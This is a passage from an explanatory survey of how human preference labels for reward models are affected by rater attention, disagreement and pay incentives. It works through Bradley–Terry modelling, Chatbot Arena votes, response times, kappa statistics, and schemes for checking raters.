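One approach is to estimate in advance how well a rater can judge a given pair. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how closely a rater's answers are likely to match her true values, given gaps in her knowledge and limits on her time. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did. In Xing's terms, the developer supplies a value for β from outside the labels, so the accuracy of the resulting scores depends on the accuracy of that value.

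### How many labels it takes

Even when the developer knows β, low attention greatly reduces the information in a label. Suppose there is no default and B is equally likely to be better by one unit (Δ = 1) or worse by one unit (Δ = −1). At β = 1, a label matches the considered judgement 73% of the time, a flip rate of 27%, and carries 0.16 bits. At β = 0.1, it matches 52.5% of the time and carries 0.0018 bits, so a tenfold fall in attention cuts the information by a factor of almost 90.

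For small β, the information in one comparison is proportional to the square of β. Halving β halves the expected departure from a 50% split. Random error in the observed share shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs four times as many labels to detect the smaller departure equally clearly. Each label therefore carries a quarter as much information.

Xing turns this into a minimum number of labels. Suppose the developer wants to know which of two replies is better when the considered difference is either δ or −δ, and it will accept a probability α of getting this wrong. With independent labels and no default, the number of labels n must satisfy

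n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

For δ = 1 and a 5% chance of error, the numerator is 4 × 0.9², or 3.24. The lower bound is then about 3 labels at β = 1 and 324 at β = 0.1, but the actual requirement is higher. The best procedure here is to go with the majority, which takes 11 labels at β = 1 and about 1,080 at β = 0.1 to keep the chance of error below 5%. If β could be arbitrarily close to zero, no fixed number of labels would guarantee that error rate.

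A related result covers the choice between many possible reward functions, and it applies even if the developer picks each new pair after studying all the earlier labels. The developer is limited by the total information the labels carry, which depends on raters' attention, so 10,000 labels on hard-to-judge pairs can carry less information than a few hundred on pairs that raters examined properly.

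In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is most informative when its outcome is close to 50–50, so developers commonly try to save money by seeking out pairs on which raters are split. But under Xing's model, some of those pairs are split because nobody can see the difference. More labels for the two tenancy summaries would then add almost no information unless the raters also got more time or better tools for checking them.

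### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can also mislead a developer with unlimited data. Xing shows this with three answers to one prompt, whose considered scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The example has no defaults. Raters easily see that B is better than C, but they have trouble seeing what makes A better than either. For example, B and C might share a layout, so that C's mistake stands out beside B, while A takes a different approach whose merits are clear only on a close reading.

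The developer collects equal numbers of labels for the three pairs and fits Bradley–Terry scores. Xing works out the order for weak signals and reports that it also holds at the moderate signal strength used in this table.

| Comparison | Δ | β | Raters who choose the better answer | Share that the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
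| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right in every row. But the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B above A.

The fit goes wrong because the Bradley–Terry model requires log-odds to add up. If A beats B by 0.4 in log-odds and B beats C by 2, A should beat C by 2.4, or 92% of the time. Raters chose A over C only 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.4. No three scores can produce all these results, so the fitted scores are a compromise. B's large win over C raises B's score, A's narrow win over C lowers A's, and A's win over B is too small to keep A above B.

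The outcome also depends on how many labels the developer collects for each pair. With weak signals, A comes out ahead if there are more than twice as many labels comparing A with B as there are for each of the other pairs. Two developers could therefore hire the same raters to judge the same three answers and end up with opposite rankings.

Xing argues that a more flexible model would not solve the general problem, because it still could not separate quality from attention and defaults. That is right about the sizes of the gaps, but such a model would help in this example. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a General Preference Model that represents each output with several numbers instead of one, so the strengths of preference need not add up. Such a model could reproduce all three percentages and would rank A first, since A wins both its comparisons. If defaults were strong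 enough to reverse a majority, though, its ranking would be as wrong as the Bradley–Terry model's.

### Testing the votes in Chatbot Arena

Differences between scores always sum to zero round a loop, but the log-odds in the three-answer example sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 going from A to B to C and back to A, so no set of scores can produce them. Researchers call the part of the data that no scores can produce cyclic. Data can have a cyclic part even if nobody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because the strengths of the preferences can be inconsistent when their order is not.

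Xing applied this check to 57,477 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, covering 64 models. Xing left out ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Random variation in the votes would produce some cyclic patterns even if each model had a single true score. To find out how much, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores and used them to simulate the same number of votes 2,000 times. The cyclic share of the variation in log-odds averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was 4.2% in the real votes (p = 0.008). The real votes are therefore unlikely to have been generated by one score per model.

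But the misfit is tiny. The best set of scores loses about 0.0034 bits per comparison, or nearer 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise, so a single score per model seems to rank chatbots almost as well as anything could. The finding also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted them as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06, and when sparsely compared pairs were also included, it lost statistical significance altogether.

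The test also does not show that attention is the cause. Xing acknowledges that the votes combine many people and many prompts, and that this alone could create cycles. If visitors asked one pair of models mostly about code and another pair mostly for poems, the results could form a cycle even if every voter read every word. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) offers another explanation, that different attributes dominate different comparisons. A fully attentive rater might choose between A and B on humour, between B and C on accuracy, and between A and C on length. The Arena result is consistent with Xing's theory and with both of these explanations.

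Most developers couldn't run this check on their own training data. It requires many votes on pairs that share outputs, and in large-scale training, annotators usually compare each pair only once.

### What response times add

A developer can learn only the total η + βΔ from labels, so separating the parts requires a second kind of measurement. One candidate is the time a rater takes to answer. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that response time takes almost no effort to record. It can also depend on the size of a difference even when the choice does not.

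Xing tested this on data from a perceptual experiment by Gabriela Tavares and colleagues. In the experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer in angle to a target. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference on every trial.

A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their sensitivity also varied greatly. The slope that links the true difference to the log-odds, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. When the difference is small, information scales with the square of β, so a label from the most sensitive participant could carry up to 36 times as much information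 as one from the least sensitive.

Eye movements seemed to act like a default. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one full step of real difference. People may look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it, so this association need not mean that looking changed their choices.

Xing notes that judging angles differs from judging preferences, and that response time depends on task difficulty. The experiment also differs from the tenancy summaries in that the experimenters varied the size of the difference but did not hide large differences where people would fail to look. The data therefore can't show whether response times distinguish a near-tie from an overlooked difference.

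In the drift-diffusion model, a standard theory of decision times that psychologists developed in the 1970s, evidence builds up in a person's mind at an average rate v, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold b on one side or the other. The rate reflects how much better one option seems, and the threshold reflects how cautious the person is. The log-odds of the choice are 2bv, so choices depend only on the product of the two. The average time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), which also depends on their ratio, so average time can't separate the rate from the threshold on its own but can when combined with choices.

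A hasty rater with a strong preference (b = 0.5, v = 1) and a cautious rater with a weak one (b = 2, v = 0.25) both have log-odds of 1 and choose their favourite 73% of the time, but the cautious rater takes 16 times as long. If everyone has the same threshold, the developer can score each choice as +1 or −1 and divide the average score by the average time to get a number proportional to the strength of preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this ratio.

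Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the developer doesn't need to know the threshold in advance. It can estimate the threshold from the fastest responses, then use choices and response times to recover the average preference of a population, even if each anonymous rater contributes only one label. They tried the method on 98 people choosing between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. Estimates from choices alone were close to the target, and adding response times brought them slightly closer (a similarity of 0.998 against about 0.993, where 1 is a perfect match). The method assumes that all raters share a threshold, but Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time.

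Even under ideal conditions, the model separates strength of preference from caution, but not quality from attention. A rater who never reads as far as the wrong notice period accumulates no evidence about it, so her v is close to zero, just as it is for two equally good poems. Her choices and response times could look the same in both cases.

Results on real language-model data have been discouraging so far. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 crowd workers. They ranked each worker's comparisons by speed and trained the model to predict larger score gaps for the faster ones. On simulated data, this approach had matched standard training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. On MultiPref it did poorly, and they concluded that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength there. They suspect this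 is because workers also had to rate strength and write justifications, which lengthened the recorded times. Using the workers' own ratings of "slight" or "clear" preference instead improved accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could have been chance. Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair improved it by 3 points.

Raw response times are also noisy. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), where people scored educational conversations, the median response took 4.1 seconds and the longest took more than 24 hours, presumably because someone had walked away from the screen. Individual raters' medians ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. De Langis and colleagues found a slight link between time and difficulty when people compared model replies. Pairs of raters who disagreed spent 338 milliseconds per word reading, compared with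 315 for pairs who agreed.

A developer could tell a near-tie from an overlooked difference more directly by changing how much raters notice. For example, the developer could show the tenancy summaries to a new group with the two statements of the notice period highlighted. If the split moved from 50% to 90%, the first group had probably overlooked the difference. If it stayed at 50%, raters probably didn't think the difference mattered. Xing names such interventions as a next step for research. They carry a risk, because whoever does the highlighting also influences what raters consider important.

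## What disagreement between raters shows

When several people label the same pair of replies, how often they agree tells the developer little unless the developer knows why they agree or disagree. Careful raters can disagree because their tastes differ, and agreement can come from careless habits that raters share. Many developers still treat agreement as a measure of quality, and some schemes pay raters for matching one another.

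### How often raters agree

In 2022, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic reported that its crowd workers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. Later figures also vary widely. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement between humans on 300 prompts, even though raters could also declare a tie. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, with two students to each pair. The two gave the same answer 59% of the time when they could choose A, B or no preference. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), any two people choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed 56% of the time.

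These percentages are hard to compare, because people who answer at random also agree sometimes, and how often depends on the options. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two people tossing coins between two buttons agree half the time, so 56% agreement about persuasiveness gives a kappa of only 0.12. The students chose A in 43% of cases, B in 37% and neither in 20%. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 36% of the time, so 59% agreement gives a kappa of 0.36. The raw figures are three points apart, but the students' agreement was three times as far above chance. (Dsouza and Kovatchev report 0.40, because they use a weighted kappa that counts A against B as a worse mismatch than A against no preference.)

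Kappa can also make high agreement look poor when one answer is rare. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of their annotations. If each had given the more common of two answers 96% of the time, chance agreement would have been 92.3% and kappa about 0.04. A variant of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50% gives 0.85, and the study reports this kind of figure. The choice of statistic matters more for labels such as "harmful" and "harmless" than for preference labels, because raters usually choose left and right about equally often when a developer shuffles the replies between the two sides.

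Agreement between raters is modest in two large public datasets that keep several labels per pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports weighted kappas of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues used to test response times, covers about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each reply separately, and the difference between a person's two scores indicates which reply she preferred.

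Experts can agree more closely, at least on narrower questions. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts rating emotional-support replies reached a kappa of 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on how far it helped the user see the situation differently. The samples were small, so the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.85. The experts also rated one named quality at a time. Choosing the better reply requires deciding how much each quality matters, so two experts who agree on every quality could still disagree about which reply is better.

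### From agreement to error

Suppose one reply in every pair really is better, and two raters each pick the wrong one with probability e, independently of each other. They then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², the same formula that gave a flip rate from one person's repeated labels. Agreement of 73% implies that each rater is wrong about 16% of the time. An error rate of 84% would fit too, so the calculation assumes that raters do better than chance. On these assumptions, a majority vote of three raters is wrong about 7% of the time.

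This calculation underestimates the error rate when raters share a bias. Suppose that in a fifth of pairs the worse reply has the neater layout, and every rater prefers it for that reason. On the other pairs, each rater errs independently about 21% of the time. Overall agreement is still 73%, but each rater is wrong on 37% of pairs, not the 16% calculated above. Adding more raters corrects only the independent mistakes, so the majority's error rate cannot fall below 20%.

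The same problem affects labels from language models. The *TaP* test found agreement above 90% between models, compared with nearly 80% between people. Models trained on similar text and preference data probably share some habits, so their greater agreement is weak evidence of greater accuracy.

The calculation also fails if neither reply is better by any standard the raters share. Suppose 84% of raters like plain answers, 16% like chatty ones, and every pair contains one of each. Two raters picked at random will agree 73% of the time, as before, even though nobody has made a mistake.

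### Estimating each rater's accuracy

Raters differ in skill, and a developer without an answer key would like to know which ones to trust. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979. Their example was a set of patients whom several doctors had assessed and whose true condition nobody knew.

The method starts by guessing the right answers, for instance by majority vote. It then estimates each rater's accuracy by comparing her labels with those guesses, and makes new guesses, giving more weight to the more accurate raters. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. The full version gives each rater a separate error rate for each possible answer, since a doctor may miss an illness more often than he diagnoses one that isn't there.

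With three raters, agreement rates can be enough to work out each rater's accuracy without knowing the correct labels. A rater's edge is twice her accuracy minus one, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If two raters err independently, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their edges. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Cleo on 58%, and Ben and Cleo on 56%. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Ana's edge squared is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so her edge is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. Ben's accuracy is 80% and Cleo's is 60%. Two raters would give only one product for two unknown edges, which isn't enough to solve for either.

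These estimates can overturn a majority. If Ana chooses A while Ben and Cleo choose B, and both replies were equally likely to be better beforehand, there is a 60% chance that A is better.

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each pair has one right answer, that raters err independently, and that a rater is equally accurate on every pair with the same right answer. If Ana and Ben both mistake neat layouts for quality, they will agree more often and the method will overestimate their accuracy.

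Differences in taste cause a worse problem. Suppose Ana and Ben like rhyming couplets and agree on 90% of poems, while Cleo prefers jokes and agrees with each of them only 40% of the time. The same arithmetic gives Ana and Ben an accuracy of 95% and Cleo 39%, which is below chance. The method would count her vote for a poem as mild evidence against it, even if she read every line and would give the same answers next month.

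### Three explanations for an even split

Suppose a thousand people each label the two goldfish poems once, nobody records who gave which label, and the result is an even split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that three different populations could produce this result. All the raters might waver, each picking either poem half the time. Half the raters might consistently prefer one poem and half the other. Or no rater might have a strict preference, and each might choose at random because the screen requires an answer.

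| Population | Labels for B | Two raters disagree | One rater contradicts herself when asked again | Raters who decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two settled camps | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a strict preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices supply only the two columns after the population column, and every row is the same in those columns, so more labels of the same kind would not show which population the labels came from. But the sensible response depends on the population. If raters waver, the developer can average more labels. If there are camps, it might train a model that adapts to the user. If nobody has a preference, it might ask a different question or leave the pair out.

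Saravanan and colleagues describe each pair with three numbers:

- μ is the share of forced choices for B minus the share for A.
- α is the share of answers that would be "no strict preference" if the screen allowed it.
- τ measures persistent disagreement, the differences between raters that remain when each is asked again. To calculate it, count an answer of B as +1, A as −1 and no preference as 0, take each rater's long-run average, and find the variance of those averages across raters.

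Forced choices reveal μ, but they limit α and τ only through the inequalities α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

These limits are loose even for lopsided splits. When 73% of labels favour B, μ is 0.46, so α could be as high as 0.54. At that maximum, 46% of raters prefer B, nobody prefers A, and the other 54% have no preference and choose A and B equally often. A developer who assumed that every label expressed a preference would wrongly conclude that 27% of raters prefer A.

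This assumes that people without a preference choose evenly. If they don't, the labels can misrepresent μ as well. Suppose 40% of raters have no preference, three quarters of those pick the longer reply to get past the screen, and the remaining raters are evenly divided. The longer reply then gets 60% of the labels, although only half of the raters with a preference favour it.

### Asking again, and letting raters decline

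A developer can measure persistent disagreement by putting some questions to the same rater twice. With labels scored as +1 and −1, the probability that two of them differ is (1 − the average of their product) / 2. For labels from two different raters, the average product is μ². Two labels from one rater share whatever leaning she has, which raises the average to μ² + τ. Subtracting one probability from the other gives

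disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters = τ / 2

If two raters disagree on a pair 40% of the time, and a rater asked twice contradicts herself 25% of the time, the difference is 0.15 and τ is 0.30. More than a third of the disagreement between raters (0.15 out of 0.40) is then persistent. The rest is inconsistency that would also appear if the same rater were asked twice.

At least two very different populations fit all the figures in this example, where τ is 0.30 and B wins about 72% of the labels. In one, half the raters almost always choose B and the other half choose it 45% of the time, so the raters differ mostly in how much they care. In the other, four fifths choose B 86% of the time and one fifth choose it only 18% of the time, so a real minority wants A. A τ of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of raters belong to a dissenting camp. The developer would need more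 answers from each rater to tell the two populations apart.

Repeats also can't distinguish wavering from having no preference, since both produce contradictions. Raters need a way to decline, and the share who use it measures α directly. Of the 821 judgements that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept after quality checks, 18% were "about the same", close to the students' 20% for no preference. But a single button combines several states. A rater may press it because they find the poems equally good, find them impossible to compare, have no attitude to either, or want to finish early. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons for a tie and for "cannot compare" would measure those two shares separately, provided raters use them as intended.

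The formula for τ assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, apart from her stable leaning. This assumption fails when raters remember their first answer and repeat it. If a third of raters in the example do this, self-contradiction falls from 25% to about 17% and the estimate of τ rises from 0.30 to 0.47. A longer delay between the two answers reduces this problem but gives people more time to change their minds. Habit can also be mistaken for conviction, since a rater who always presses the left-hand button will look perfectly consistent unless the developer swaps the replies.

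Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data generated from the model used in their proofs. With 512 ordinary labels per pair and up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with an option to decline, a simple rule could reliably identify which of three responses a pair called for. With ordinary labels alone, it did little better than chance. This confirms the algebra but cannot show that real raters behave as the model assumes. The simulated pairs were also far from the thresholds between responses. Closer cases need many more labels to guarantee success. For one pair whose τ and α lie 0.1 from their thresholds, about 15,000 repeats and 61,000 ordinary labels keep the risk of a wrong decision to 5%. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer labels would often be enough. A developer could spend less by averaging the formula over thousands of pairs, which would give the typical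 amount of persistent disagreement without showing which pairs have it.

Real studies offer only hints of what such a test would find. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two replies on a five-point scale. Agreement on overall similarity was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 (a measure related to kappa that allows for many raters and missing answers). But when raters saw a pair again after a long delay, with the replies in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. This suggests stable differences between people, though one point is a sizeable change on a five-point scale, and the study measured similarity rather than preference.

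The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study were less steady when the format changed. Each of them chose between the replies and, at another time, scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. The reply a student scored higher matched the one she had chosen, with ties matching "no preference", in only 60% of cases. Two different students making the same choice agreed 59% of the time. Changing the question therefore moved the answers about as much as changing the person did, at least on this measure. (Kappa favours the same student slightly, by 0.50 to 0.40.)

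### Error or legitimate difference

Training on a majority vote assumes that disagreement comes from rater error. This is reasonable for the medication doses, where one answer is dangerous regardless of raters' opinions, and for the tenancy summaries, where most raters overlooked a mistake. Others argue that people often disagree because they want different things or understand the request differently, and that a developer who corrects for this disagreement loses information.

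Zhang and colleagues argue from what raters disagreed about that their differences can be legitimate. They counted preferences as diverging when raters disagreed on which reply was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this measure, preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters strongly preferred opposite replies on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

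The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned possible causes, often more than one to a pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of difficulty | 10% | 10% |
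| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste, not rater error, explains most disagreement. In one example, a user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). In one reply, the assistant described itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it produced a command prompt and waited for instructions. Both are defensible readings of the request. Another user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, and raters had to choose between a 356-word reply that went through the considerations and a 53-word reply that said it depends on the person.

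That conclusion goes further than their method allows, because they inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the raters. When two replies differ in length, the raters may still have disagreed because one rater skimmed. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas just under 0.6. The analysis also didn't include repeat ratings, so it can't show how many of the dissenting raters would dissent again. It does establish that most disagreements arise on pairs where a reasonable person could go either way, so assuming that one rater is wrong is a poor default.

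Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the rating format affects which pairs look contentious. They called a pair ambiguous if two raters were at least three points apart on a five-point scale. When students chose between replies, 13% of pairs were ambiguous, but these had only a 25% overlap with the pairs that were ambiguous when students scored replies separately. They infer that disagreement depends more on the task than on the pair. The low overlap may be partly an artefact of having only two raters per pair, since chance then has a large influence on which pairs show a wide gap. They also report that removing ambiguous pairs raised kappa from 0.43 to 0.72 and left a high-quality dataset. But removing the pairs on which raters disagree is bound to raise agreement, whether or not it improves quality.

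A stronger version of the argument for difference is that several replies can be right at once. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the year Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah and Sarawak, so either year may be a sensible answer, depending on what the question means. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians which of three replies to each prompt were acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority. A method that keeps only the most popular reply would discard the other acceptable ones.

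The 79% shows that participants accepted replies freely, not that they judged them from distinct cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they saw, and if each had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. Evidence for distinct cultural perspectives has to come from the reasons participants wrote down. A person can also find two replies acceptable and clearly prefer one. A forced choice is then an honest record of her preference, but it omits that she would have been content with the other reply.

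Whether dissent counts as error also depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. Even persistent disagreement doesn't show whether the dissent is an error, because two raters who understand their role differently may keep disagreeing until the developer clarifies the instructions.

### Majority votes and models that predict a spread

A majority vote reduces several labels to one, so a 3–2 split among five raters looks the same as a 5–0 result. If the raters make independent mistakes about a shared standard, little is lost, because the majority is usually right. But if they have different tastes, the vote exaggerates the larger group's share. Suppose 60% of people prefer concise replies, and five people chosen at random vote on each pair. The concise reply wins the majority in 68% of pairs, so the Bradley–Terry gap in its favour rises from 0.41 to 0.77.

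Training on every label avoids this exaggeration but still gives each reply only one score. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap between scores. A gap of 0.41 could mean that every rater slightly prefers the concise reply, or that 60% firmly prefer it and 40% firmly prefer the other.

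In practice, reward models often don't show even the smaller gap. Zhang and colleagues found that their models scored one reply above the other by about as much on diverging pairs as on agreed ones, whether they trained on majority votes or on all the labels. When they tested whether a small gap could identify a diverging pair, their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model acting as judge did no better at separating the two kinds of pair, and on MultiPref it picked a winner in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

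Some reward models predict a spread of opinion instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues propose one that predicts an average and a variance for each reply, and learns from whether raters called their preference slight or significant. It predicted which reply raters would prefer as accurately as the Bradley–Terry model did, but the gain in identifying disagreement was modest. Only 62% of the time on MultiPref, and 58% on HelpSteer2, did it rank a randomly chosen pair of replies that divided raters as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed.

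Plain preference labels alone cannot determine how widely judgements of a reply spread. If scores follow normal distributions, the probability of choosing one reply over another depends on the gap between their averages divided by their combined spread, so tripling both leaves every prediction unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that the spread can be determined by adding two yes-or-no labels per reply, which record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high bar. For example, suppose the bars are at 0 and 2, and half of all judgements place a reply above the high bar, so its average score is 2. If 84% of judgements place it above the low bar, its standard deviation is 2, and if 98% do, its standard deviation is about 1. Fang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four datasets with diverging preferences. Existing datasets lack the extra labels, so they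 took them from other reward models and language-model judges, which means the scale of the spread depends partly on model outputs.

If half the raters love a reply and half hate it, their ratings should have two peaks, which a normal distribution can't represent because it has only one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that can represent both peaks because it assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. Its main tests measure how well the model ranks replies, so they don't show whether the peaks it predicts correspond to real groups of people.

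If each rater judges each pair only once, even an accurate estimate of the spread in their labels doesn't reveal its cause. Raters who waver and raters who consistently disagree with each other can produce identical labels, and a model trained on those labels will predict the same spread in both cases.

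## Checks and pay that reward careful rating

A rater may be able to tell which of two tenancy summaries is better, and have no wish to mislead anyone, but not care what the model learns. Careful reading takes time and effort, and the developer sees only which button she pressed.

### Why flat pay favours quick answers

Suppose a rater earns $1 per pair of summaries. She makes $12 an hour if she spends five minutes reading both summaries to the end, but $120 an hour if she spends 30 seconds glancing at their layouts.

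Fair hourly rates don't remove the incentive to rush if the payment for a task is fixed in advance. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of how people label subjective material with help from language models, paid Prolific workers $12 an hour and raised the payment if the task took longer than estimated. This protects slow workers, but someone who finishes in half the estimated time still earns twice the intended rate.

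Paying strictly by the hour removes the reward for rushing but doesn't reward reading, and a supervisor who worries about idle raters may set a quota or a time limit. If the limit is two minutes and the summaries take five to read, even a conscientious rater has to skim.

Economists call this problem moral hazard. In the standard model, a rater decides how much care to take by weighing her pay against her effort. With flat pay, she earns the same however careful she is, so her best choice is to take no care. Real raters are often more careful than this, because they take pride in the work, find it interesting or fear losing access to future jobs. Fear of losing jobs only motivates them if somebody can detect careless work.

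### Careless work that somebody noticed

Scale AI supplies labelled data to AI developers. The business magazine *Inc.* obtained internal documents about Scale's "Bulba Experts" programme, which helped to train Google's AI systems. According to Futurism's account of the documents, Scale was supposed to staff the programme with experts in relevant fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with submissions described in the documents as "spam", including gibberish, incorrect information and text generated by GPT. The documents don't establish how much of this material reached Google or entered training.

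When researchers have answers to check against, they sometimes discard much of the work they collect. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to work out whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 out of 41 crowd workers, largely for inattention, but still had to pay them. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from a nominal $40.98 to $93.33. Students recruited locally cost $68.75 per 100 examples, which was more than the crowd workers' nominal cost but less than their actual cost.

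Raters can also hand the work to a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. The share is probably lower for preference labels, since pressing a button at random is quicker than consulting a chatbot. Raters have more reason to use one when they must also write a justification or check a long technical answer.

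A chatbot's choice may be sensible and may match what most people would say, but it gives the developer no information about the rater's private judgement. A developer that pays for human labels to correct a model's habits could end up with labels that reflect the same habits in another model.

### Judging or flipping a coin

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe careless rating with a simple model. For each pair, the rater either judges the replies properly or flips a coin. Call the share of pairs that she judges properly q. If a proportion p of careful people would choose reply B, then

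P(she chooses B) = qp + (1 − q)/2

With p at 73% and q at 80%, the probability is 68%. The developer sees only the label, so it doesn't know which pairs were labelled by coin flip.

The model allows for honest disagreement. In this example, even a fully careful rater chooses A 27% of the time, so an unpopular label is weak evidence of carelessness. The developer also can't judge a rater by how well the finished AI model performs, because training combines her labels with those of many other people, and often with labels from AI systems, and the results arrive late.

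The model makes two simplifications that matter later. It gives q the same value for every pair, although a rater is surely more tempted to skip a long contract than a short poem. It also assumes that careless labels are fair coin flips.

### Checking labels against an expert

Developers usually check a rater by picking n of the rater's labels at random, having an expert label the same pairs, and counting how often the two agree. A developer might want raters to take full care on at least 95% of pairs, and impose a penalty if their agreement with the expert falls below 80%.

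Agreement with an expert is a weak test of a rater's care when people's tastes differ. Suppose every pair divides careful people 73 to 27, and the expert's choices vary as much as anyone else's. A rater who judges every pair will match the expert 60.6% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of them will match 58.5% of the time. Telling the two raters apart, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes about 5,800 inspected labels. If the expert always chose the reply the majority preferred, the match rates would be 73% and 68%, and about 1,060 labels would be enough.

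Liu and colleagues calculated a best case for four public datasets. They assumed that the reviewer knows exactly how careful people would divide on each pair, which no real expert does. Even then, the reviewer would need to inspect between 100 and 500 labels to reduce the combined risk of error to a reasonable level on PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The reviewer would need far fewer on Skywork, where one reply is usually much better than the other.

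These calculations use estimates of how opinion divides. The estimates came from reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, from GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback, and from human ratings of separate qualities for HelpSteer. The results show how the number of checks depends on the mix of clear and close pairs, but they are less reliable for predicting the exact number for a given group of raters.

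If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the developer assesses her weekly, an expert would have to inspect several hundred of them each week. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer with the budget for this could have the experts label the data themselves, and would then need a way to check the experts. Expert review can also teach raters to give the labels the reviewer wants.

### Asking the same rater twice

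The proposed alternative is to compare the rater with herself. The developer adds n repeated pairs to her work and counts how often her second label matches her first. A rater who labels by coin flip would match her earlier label half the time on average, whereas a careful rater with settled preferences should nearly always match hers.

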